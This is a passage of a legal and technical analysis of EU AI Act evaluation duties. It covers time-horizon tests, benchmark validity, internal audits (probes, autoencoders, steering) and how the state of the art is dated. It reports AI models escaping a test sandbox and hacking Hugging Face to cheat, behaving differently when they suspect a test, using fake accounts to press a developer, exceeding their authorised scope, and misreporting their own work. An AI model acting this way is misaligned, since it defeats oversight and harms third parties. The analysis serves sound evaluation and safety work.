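Comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. If a set of tasks is easy for AI, it raises every model's horizon, so much of the error cancels out when models are compared. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

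A time horizon is useful to signatories for checking whether a new model is more capable than an older one on the same tasks, but it is much less suitable as a fixed risk limit. If a signatory promised extra safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, an interval from 5 to 66 hours would not show whether the model had reached that horizon.

### Baselines, scaffolding and scoring errors

Human baselines for week-long tasks are expensive. Four attempts at each of 30 tasks, at 40 hours per attempt, would take 4,800 hours, almost twice the 2,529 hours of human work in the original study. At an assumed $100 an hour, they would cost $480,000. A frontier developer can afford this, but finding enough skilled people and waiting for them to finish could take months. Some attempts would fail, and METR leaves failed attempts out of its average. ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise time horizons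 by 28–47%.

Longer tasks may also change what a horizon means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) fitted a flexible curve to METR's older data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 hours, where the older tasks end. Evaluators need to repeat this check on the new tasks.

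That results depend on scaffolding seems a less serious objection when the scaffolding is competent. After METR switched to Inspect, two of five models scored significantly lower on the old tasks, but on the expanded set, o3's time horizon was nearly the same with Inspect (119 minutes) as with the previous software (116 minutes). The choice of tasks matters more, since leaving out the publicly available ones cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to just over 7.

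Scoring errors can do greater damage. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two requirements. Task validity means that only an agent with the ability being tested can complete the task. Outcome validity means that the check passes only if the agent has completed the task. In τ-bench, a customer-service test, some requests were impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent was supposed to refuse them. An agent that returned empty answers passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o did.

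Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and shortcomings in reporting in all ten. Their checklist has developers isolate agents from the answers, remove leftovers from earlier runs and test the scoring program. Applying it to CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, reduced the overestimation of agents' success by 33 percentage points. Because these flaws are fixable, they justify auditing a benchmark before relying on it rather than rejecting the whole method.

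### Reliability and real work

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes twelve measures that cover consistency, robustness to small changes, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and the severity of its errors. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always solves the same seven of ten tasks and never solves the other three scores 1, while an agent with a 70% chance of solving each task scores 0.16.

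Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy across 15 models and two benchmarks. They exclude the severity of errors from their overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. A signatory assessing loss of control should do the same, since an agent that deletes a database once in 100 runs may still have an excellent success rate. Low reliability is less reassuring for deliberate misuse, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

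It is also uncertain how well clean, automatically scored tasks predict performance on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work. At 80% success, the METR-style figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the METR-style figures from a separate index of AI capabilities, so the comparison is indirect. Part of the gap may also come from whose time the companies measured, since insiders work much faster than contractors. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to read a week-long horizon as the ability to replace an employee for a week.

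Open-world evaluations address this problem by giving an agent a messy real-world task and studying closely what it does. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues) introduces CRUX, a group of 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry who plan to run these evaluations regularly. In their first experiment, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It made two errors, and a person had to correct one of them. The group told Apple about the result a month before publishing it, because people could use the same ability to flood the store with spam.

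One such success shows that something is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would happen. An agent with only a 5% success rate could still succeed on its first attempt. Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly either, because Apple may change its rules or review process. Open-world evaluations therefore fit the Code's requirement for open-ended testing better than its requirement for reproducible measurements. They can also reveal limits that a time horizon misses. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, bases the conclusion in its title on a later CRUX experiment.

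### The July 2026 escape

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models did this to cheat on an evaluation. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) calls the incident the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems.

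*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, 2026) had already reported milder signs of the same behaviour. Some agents searched Hugging Face for the benchmark they were taking instead of solving the task. These agents had internet access, so they did not need to break out.

For a model with strong hacking skills, a test protocol without secure containment can no longer plausibly count as state of the art. Article 55 arguably concerns the quality of a measurement rather than the safety of the test site, but the two are hard to separate here because an agent that escapes to find the answers also invalidates its score. Zhu and colleagues had already recommended isolating agents from the answers in 2025. The incident shows that this isolation must also withstand the model's own hacking ability, including its ability to find previously unknown flaws.

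No barrier is certain to hold, so a provider also needs live monitoring and a way to stop a run. It should keep real passwords and customer data out of the agent's reach, and decide in advance whom to warn if an agent escapes. Stricter isolation can make a test less realistic, because a hacking agent without internet access cannot download tools as a real attacker would. Providing local copies of the tools and websites it needs can restore some of the realism. Open-world evaluations deliberately involve contact with the outside world, so they have to rely more on limited accounts and close human supervision.

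OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is encouraging, but containment is still necessary. Even 100 trials without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of 3%, and evaluators also have to test helpful-only and fine-tuned versions, which may behave differently.

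### Placement and the resulting duty

| Kind of test | Most plausible level | Duty of a signatory to the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically checked tasks of up to about a working day | State of the art | Run them for cyberattacks and loss of control, or use an equally advanced test |
| Tasks of a week or more | Close to the state of the art | Hard to omit if the model completes most of the shorter tasks |
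| Open-world evaluations | State of science, with some practical success | Optional, but a good way to carry out open-ended testing |

These placements follow the validation view. They would be less certain if based on adoption, because only four of the nine developers in the mid-2026 matrix had confirmed that they use long agentic tasks. Supporters of research-stage methods would require all three kinds. Those who consider no method mature could accept a time horizon as a rough guide to progress, but not as a measure of danger.

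A signatory will struggle to find an equally advanced substitute for long agentic task evaluations when assessing the risk of cyberattacks or loss of control. Expert red-teamers can attack a network with a model's help, but that doesn't show what the model would do alone. Week-long tasks still have too few measured human completion times to qualify fully as state of the art. But once a model has saturated the shorter tasks, week-long tasks are the best available test of how far its abilities extend, and a signatory that omits them would have to assume the model is highly capable.

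A provider should document the task set, scaffolding, token budget, number of runs and source of the human completion times, whether or not it has signed the Code, so that its protocol is "standardised" in the sense of Article 55. It should also decide before the first run how to treat cheating, and report every case as both a safety finding and a scoring problem.

The provider does not need a score from METR, which keeps most of its tasks private and does not test every model. The provider can build comparable tasks or hire another evaluator. A good set of long tasks takes months to prepare, so this work has to start well before the model is ready.

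## Audits of a model's internals

An audit of a model's internals examines the numbers the network computes to produce an answer, whereas agentic tasks, red-teaming and uplift trials judge a model by its output. Such audits matter most for loss of control, because a model that behaved well only when it detected signs of a test would pass every behavioural test it recognised.

### Models that suspect a test

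In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and its behaviour may not change. If it does change, the effect on test results could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test conversations, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.08% of them. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 1,000 test conversations is then about 45% (0.9992¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45).

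Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the outside evaluation company Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Filtering the training data may not help much. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes a small training run in which evaluation awareness rose even though the team had removed the examples that showed it.

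Evaluation awareness can also make behaviour worse. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

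Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. Good behaviour in the test is consistent with both explanations, so deciding between them requires other evidence.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes, and every layer of the network updates this list. The three main audit techniques work with the list, called x below.

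A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, w·x + b. The evaluator collects activations from examples labelled "honest" or "deceptive", then uses software to find the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups. With only two activations, w might be (2, −1) and b might be −1. The activations (3, 1) then score 4 and are flagged, while (1, 2) score −1 and pass. A probe takes little compute to run, but it detects only what its labelled examples represent. If the deceptive examples all came from dramatic stories, the probe may detect drama rather than deception.

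A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation vector x as a sum of a few "features" from a long dictionary: x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction and most of the strengths f are zero. Training minimises the squared rebuilding error plus a penalty, λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …), which keeps the number of active features small. People or AI models then read the passages that activate a feature and name it, for example "flattery". The method can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but the rebuilt x is never exact and the names can be wrong.

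Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, replacing x with x + αv. The direction v is usually the average difference between activations on contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones, and α sets the strength. If the model's behaviour changes, the direction probably influences that behaviour rather than just correlating with it. Too large an α can make the model incoherent, so a careful evaluator also tries random directions of the same size.

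Even an accurate probe raises many false alarms when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain deception, and a probe catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 95 deceptive transcripts and 999 honest ones, so fewer than 9% of its flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. The probe is still useful for deciding what to read, because reviewers would find 95 of the 100 deceptive transcripts by reading only 1,094. But the number of flags would overstate the number of deceptive transcripts about elevenfold.

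### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers can check whether an audit works only if they already know what it should find, so they train a model to have a hidden aim and ask auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to secretly do whatever it believed the scoring systems in its training would reward, including odd things like adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams that didn't know the aim tried to find it. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

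This is encouraging but limited evidence for internal audits. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so it is unclear which of the two made the difference. There were also only four teams, so if access were irrelevant and exactly one team was bound to fail, the restricted team would be the one to fail a quarter of the time.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess when asked. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

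| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied batches of prompts in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied batches of prompts with the start of the answer already written | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model. The five tools that used internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. An evaluator of a commercial model wouldn't know which case applied.

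Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in March 2025. Simple linear probes detected harmful intent better than probes built on autoencoder features, and the team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

*AuditBench* may somewhat understate how useful the internal tools are. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence that the investigator failed to use, so a more capable investigator might do better. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often the tools would wrongly flag a harmless model, because each of its 56 models has a hidden behavior. Its best tools also require the investigator to control the format of the prompt, which an ordinary chat product doesn't allow.

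### Internal analysis in Claude system cards

Anthropic began including this kind of analysis in its system cards with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025. When its researchers steered the model away from its internal representation of being tested, it misbehaved more. In a similar experiment on another Claude model, steering reduced the model's remarks about being tested but had little effect on misbehaviour, so one model's result does not reliably predict another's.

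For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic monitored activations at scale across reinforcement learning transcripts. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the model's card, describes an automated pipeline that tracked autoencoder features for deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (earning a high score by unintended means). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* relays Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts, internal evidence showed that the model considered that it might be in a test but did not say so. This was especially common in scenarios relevant to loss of control, such as resisting shutdown.

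By September the method had changed, and for Claude Mythos 5.1 Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. A Claude-based investigator compared these descriptions with what the model had written, and people reviewed the patterns it found. In one coding session, the model wrote that its new game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, but the descriptions indicated that the model "never actually ran it in the session". The model had no tool for running code, so the audit was demonstrably right in this case.

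Another finding is harder to confirm. In a simulated conversation spanning many months, the model responded well to a user who had become dependent on it. The descriptions suggested that it represented the exchange as a graded exercise, although nothing in the conversation mentioned grading. Much later, the model's visible reasoning briefly mentioned the possibility that the scenario was a test, which supports this interpretation but doesn't prove it.

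Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in this analysis, but all the activations came from an early version of the model. Other monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts, so the analysis is a poor guide to how common the patterns are.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 does give frequencies. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, and a judge model scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's sense of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is lower than UK AISI's 96% partly because it excludes cases where the model only considered that it might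 be in a test.

cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap. A reader who knows that awareness influenced 43% of transcripts still can't tell how far to discount the good behaviour in them. Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 steering experiment would provide at least a rough estimate.

### More readable neurons

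Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons, the network's basic units, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Two groups challenged that view in autumn 2026. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits.

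In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) supplied more systematic evidence from another open model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of neurons, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternative was random text.

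*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

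These findings could reduce the resources that audits need, because an evaluator who can read neurons directly doesn't have to train an autoencoder first. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, a difference that a low score on a knowledge test could not have revealed.

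It is less clear how far the findings extend to frontier models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs. Understanding individual neurons also falls well short of understanding a model's plans, because an aim may depend on thousands of neurons, each with an innocent description.

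### How mature the method is

Three reasons support keeping internal audits in the "state of science" category. Nobody knows the true aims of a commercial model, so an evaluator usually cannot check whether the audit's answer is correct. Most of the public evidence that these audits are routinely used before release comes from one company. There is also no agreed pass mark, and no standard specifies whether 43% is too high or what a provider should do about it.

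However, the German middle level doesn't require wide adoption or a perfect instrument. Anthropic has run these audits on a series of commercial models, in time for their releases, and found specific problems that its staff could then examine. This is the kind of practical success that matters under German law, although the evidence for it is one developer's own account.

The two arguments concern different uses of an audit. The evidence from the Claude cards supports using audits to decide which transcripts to investigate, but not treating a clean result as evidence that a model is safe, because nobody knows how many hidden aims these audits miss.

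A positive finding also needs care, since a feature named "deception" may be active only because the input is a crime novel. The provider should look for supporting evidence in the model's behaviour, reasoning or tool-use records before drawing a conclusion.

### What the Code requires

Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides for access to activations only "as appropriate", so it makes an audit of the model's internals possible without requiring one. External evaluators who assess the model before release are entitled to the same kind of access. The separate provision on free access after release mentions the model's written reasoning but not its activations.

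Measure 5.1 lists "emerging" techniques for "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" among its example safeguards. Chain of thought is the text a model writes while working on a problem, so this passage is more about the legibility of that text than the activations behind it. The word "emerging" suggests that the drafters didn't consider such techniques mature in 2025. Elsewhere, the Code lists a lack of appropriate explainability or transparency as a possible source of systemic risk. This is a reason to study a model's internals, but it doesn't prescribe a method.

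The best argument for a duty to audit a model's internals is the requirement in Appendix 3.2 to minimise the risk of deception during tests. If a model often suspects that it is being tested, its good behaviour alone is weak evidence that this risk is low. A signatory then has to run such an audit or use another technique that is at least as effective. For example, it could make its tests more realistic or train the model to remove possible sandbagging. Monitoring after release is also valuable, but it comes too late to support the decision to release.

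| Use of an internal audit | Most plausible level | Duty of a signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Running one to find suspicious transcripts and unspoken evaluation awareness | State of the art, by a narrow margin | For loss of control, run one or use an equally advanced technique against deception |
| Steering to estimate how evaluation awareness changes behaviour | Close to the state of the art | Hard to omit if the model often suspects a test and the case for release depends on its good behaviour |
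| Relying on a clean result as evidence of safety | State of science | Optional. Requires validation, and does not justify a smaller safety margin |

These placements follow the validation view. If maturity were judged by adoption, none of the three uses would be established practice. Someone who wants to require research-stage methods would make the first two uses compulsory for every highly capable model. Even someone who considers no method mature could accept an audit as a source of leads.

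A provider that wants to rely on a clean result should first measure how often its audit is wrong. It can plant known behaviours in some copies of its model, leave other copies unchanged, and have a team examine them all without knowing which is which. The unchanged copies matter because testers may suspect harmless models, as they did in UK AISI's sandbagging contest. The provider should also keep its audit tools out of training, because a model rewarded for scoring low on a deception probe may learn to evade the probe and remain deceptive.

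Providers that have not signed the Code have no express duty concerning deception during tests, but Article 55 still requires their evaluations to reflect the state of the art. To make an audit "standardised", any provider should record which version of the model it examined, how it chose the transcripts, which layers and examples it used for its probes, and where it set the threshold for a flag. It should also repeat the audit on the final model, because later training can change the activations on which a probe or autoencoder was trained.

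## Which date fixes the state of the art

Months can pass between a model's tests and its release, and a better testing method may appear in the meantime. Whether the provider then has to test again depends on which date the law uses to define the state of the art.

Article 55 of the AI Act sets no date for the state of the art. By contrast, the recital on the computing threshold, which Hannes Snellman reproduces, ties that threshold to the state of the art on the day the Act entered into force. The lack of a similar phrase in Article 55 suggests that its standard changes with the technology, but it doesn't settle which date applies in a particular case.

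### The case for each date

The wording of Article 55 best supports the date of the test. It obliges a provider to "perform model evaluation" with tools that reflect the state of the art, and a team can only use methods that exist when it does the work. This date is also the easiest for a company to plan around. But a company that knows a more demanding method is coming would benefit from testing before it arrives.

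A second candidate is the date of the model report, in which a signatory to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. At that point the signatory weighs all its evidence together, and its internal approval leaves a dated record. However, Measure 7.7 lets a signatory acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. Using the report's date could therefore hold a model to a later standard only because its report was late, which would be odd.

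The strongest single candidate is the date of release, or "placing on the market" in the Act's terms. The public is exposed to the risk from then on, and outsiders can easily verify the date. Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment at least before release, and the Act's recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first placing on the market. Under the same recital, providers should also assess risks continuously over the model's lifecycle, so dates after release matter too.

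Later updates can also set the date. If an update changes what the model can do, the old results are for a different product. Under the Code, a signatory that deliberately makes a material change must finish a new full assessment before it offers the changed model.

Finally, the relevant date could be when the regulator examines the case. If a new test shows in December that a model is dangerous, the AI Office should not have to ignore the result because the test is new. That is a good reason to let the office act on current knowledge, but it does not show that the provider broke the law in June by not using a test that did not yet exist.

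### How the Code handles better methods after release

Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". One example is a development that "materially improve[s] the state of the art of model evaluation methods". Measure 1.2 also requires a new full assessment on such grounds.

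It is unclear whether a better method is enough by itself. The Code lists it as an example, which suggests that it is. But the general condition is that something has undermined the justification, and a new test that would only confirm the old result more precisely does not do that. The better reading seems to be that a new method counts only if it undermines the justification, though a signatory often can't know what a new test will show before running it. If the original conclusion depended on a saturated benchmark or weak elicitation, the signatory should assume that the new method could change that conclusion.

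For the new assessment, Measure 1.2 and the third recital of the Code both excuse signatories from duplicating earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Signatories do not need to repeat a sound biology trial just because a better hacking test now exists. But a benchmark that has saturated since the first assessment is no longer appropriate, even if it was good at the time.

A signatory must complete the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds. Measure 3.1 also requires signatories to gather information from outside their own testing, for instance through literature reviews, and Measure 3.2 requires them to use it when they design evaluations. A company that overlooked a widely discussed method, and so updated late, would struggle to show that it had met these requirements.

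For its most capable models, a signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on a new full assessment. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk. Even if the model has not changed, the provider must still respond to better methods.

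Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to keep its safety framework "at least state-of-the-art". The signatory must assess the framework every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the framework is adequate or that it is following the framework. The framework describes methods only at a high level, so this assessment is too general to fix the date for a particular test. The assessment is more useful for planning, because the signatory has to consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. That gives it time to prepare slow methods such as uplift trials.

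### Updates and older models

The release date would be a poor choice as the only date because a provider's own updates do not create a new model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says the Commission treats all later development by the original provider, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model's lifecycle. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that this lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training. A company could release a model in 2027 and improve it until 2030 without another such run. If only the first release counted, tests from 2027 would still be enough in 2030.

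If another company modifies the model and uses more than a third of the original training compute to do so, it becomes the provider of a new model with its own release date.

The transition rule for older models also counts against using the release date to fix the state of the art. Under Article 111 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must take the steps needed to comply by 2 August 2027. If the state of the art depended on the release date, the provider of a 2024 model would have to meet the duty in 2027 with methods from 2024, before the duty applied. It is more natural to expect the provider to use the methods of 2027.

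The neighbouring rule on high-risk AI systems supports this. Apart from systems meant for public authorities, the Act generally applies to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after a set date. Article 111 sets no such condition for general-purpose models, so even an unchanged model from 2024 has to comply.

Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that the extra time to comply applies when the original and modified models were both on the market before August 2025, but not when both came later. If a model from before that date is updated after it, the Commission's view of the lifecycle suggests that the original provider keeps the 2027 deadline. A different company would have to comply immediately if its modification is large enough to create a new model.

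### The comparison with product liability

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in product liability, the law on compensating people harmed by defective products. Under the EU's 1985 directive, a producer is liable even if it was not at fault. It can escape liability by proving that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect.

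The leading case on this defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The Commission argued that British law turned strict liability into liability for negligence by testing what a producer of similar goods "might be expected" to discover. The court dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British courts would misapply the directive. It also explained that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge at the time, provided that it was "accessible", rather than on the industry's usual practice or the producer's own knowledge. The court left national courts to work out what "accessible" means in practice.

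Accessibility is a useful test for evaluation methods too. A method is accessible if its paper and code are public, but not if a rival keeps it secret. A method with a public paper but no public code falls somewhere in between. The availability criterion that The Future Society supports is more demanding, because a provider must be technically able to adopt the method. This criterion suits evaluations better, since reading about a test does not enable a company to run it.

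The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It expands the relevant knowledge from what was accessible at release to include what becomes accessible while the product remains within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply software updates still has control. According to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's text, digital technology lets manufacturers control a product after they have sold it.

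By analogy, a provider that runs a model on its own servers should keep up with new methods for as long as it offers the model. The argument is weaker for a model with downloadable weights. The provider can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it, and the recitals exclude liability when a security update is missing because the owner chose not to install it. It is therefore especially important to use the best methods before releasing such models.

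If an update substantially modifies a product, the directive's recitals treat the product as newly made available at the time of the modification, whereas under the AI Act a model remains the same model after its own provider updates it. The practical result is similar for signatories to the Code, because the Code requires a new assessment before a material change.

This comparison cannot settle the meaning of Article 55. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not apply to liability law, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Product liability also sets a higher standard, which reuschlaw's *Mandatory updates?* places at the top German level, the state of science. A court could follow product liability's approach to timing without adopting that standard.

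Other laws use other dates. According to reuschlaw, data protection law requires state-of-the-art measures for as long as a company processes the data, while under sales law the relevant date is when the risk passes to the buyer. A provider that keeps running and updating its model is more like a company processing data than a seller.

### A worked timeline

Suppose a signatory has the following (invented) schedule for assessing a model's hacking ability:

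- 1–26 March 2027: it tests the model with the best methods available.
- 10 May: a university group publishes a more realistic test that works on commercial models. It releases the code on 24 May.
- 7 June: the signatory completes its model report.
- 14 June: it releases the model in the EU.
- 11 October: it releases an update that lets the model use new software tools, which materially changes what it can do.
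- 6 December: the AI Office asks why it did not use the May test.

| Date that decides | Is the May test relevant to the June release? | Is it relevant to the October update? |
|---|---|---|
| Test | No, March methods are enough | Only if the signatory tests again |
| Model report | Yes, if it was usable by 7 June | Yes, because the update needs a new report |
| Release | Yes, if it was usable by 14 June | No, because the update is not a new model |
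| Each update | No | Yes |
| Regulator's examination | Yes, as is anything else published by December | Yes, as is anything else published by December |

The most convincing approach combines several dates. The release date is the main one for the first assessment, each material update requires a new review of the available methods, and the date when the regulator acts determines only what the provider has to do next.

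Even so, the signatory probably could not have used the May test in time for the June release. The Code's guideline for most evaluations is at least 20 business days, and there are only 15 weekdays between the release of the test's code on 24 May and the planned release of the model. A signatory that started on 24 May would have finished on 18 June at the earliest, four days late. If the test's code had come out with the paper on 10 May, there would have been 25 weekdays, enough to run the test.

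Whether the signatory should have waited those few days depends on its March results. If the model clearly failed realistic tasks with good tools, waiting would have added little. If it solved nearly all of them, the March test could no longer show how dangerous the model was, and getting a better answer would have justified a week's delay.

If the signatory released the model on schedule despite saturated results, it should not have waited until October to run the new test. It already knew about the method, so a "reasonable amount of time" would probably have ended in the summer. By October the code had been public for 20 weeks, and the signatory could justify leaving out the test only if it used an equally advanced one.

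In its answer to the AI Office, the signatory should explain separately which methods it chose in March, when it learned of the new test, why it could not run that test before release, and what it did afterwards. An even better test that came out in November would not show that the earlier decisions were wrong, but the signatory would still have to consider whether that test undermines its current case for keeping the model on the market.

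### Hindsight and outdated tests

Before an accident, the one paper that described the right test may have been among dozens the provider saw, though it can look impossible to miss afterwards. Suppose 30 promising methods appear in a year and three turn out to be better than existing ones. A provider that spent 20 business days on each of the 30 would need 600 days of team time, 90% of it for methods that turned out to be no better. Failing to identify one of the three within weeks of its publication is therefore weak evidence of negligence.

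Product liability law protects against this kind of hindsight. Under the new directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one later comes onto the market. reuschlaw argues similarly that, in software sales, a weakness should not count as an earlier defect if only new attack techniques revealed it. The same principle should apply to evaluations.

Establishing what was known at a past date can be very difficult, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site. A provider would be wise to record why it chose its methods and to keep a dated list of those it considered and rejected, because reasons recorded at the time are more credible than reasons given later.

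The opposite danger is that a test remains legally sufficient long after it has stopped being informative. The required safety margin helps a little, because it must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment. But a provider that relies on an outdated test has little basis for deciding how wide to make it.

A cut-off date could reduce both dangers. For example, a provider could consider every method that was usable 20 business days before release (17 May in the timeline). After that date, it would consider only methods that could plausibly overturn the decision to release. Slow methods would need an earlier cut-off. Neither the Act nor the Code contains such a rule.

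The proposed register of state-of-the-art measures could provide an official date, especially if the AI Office gave providers a fixed period to adopt each new entry. But the office has few staff and might take months to assess a method. A provider that already knew of a better test for a severe risk and could run it should not be excused because the test was not yet on the register.
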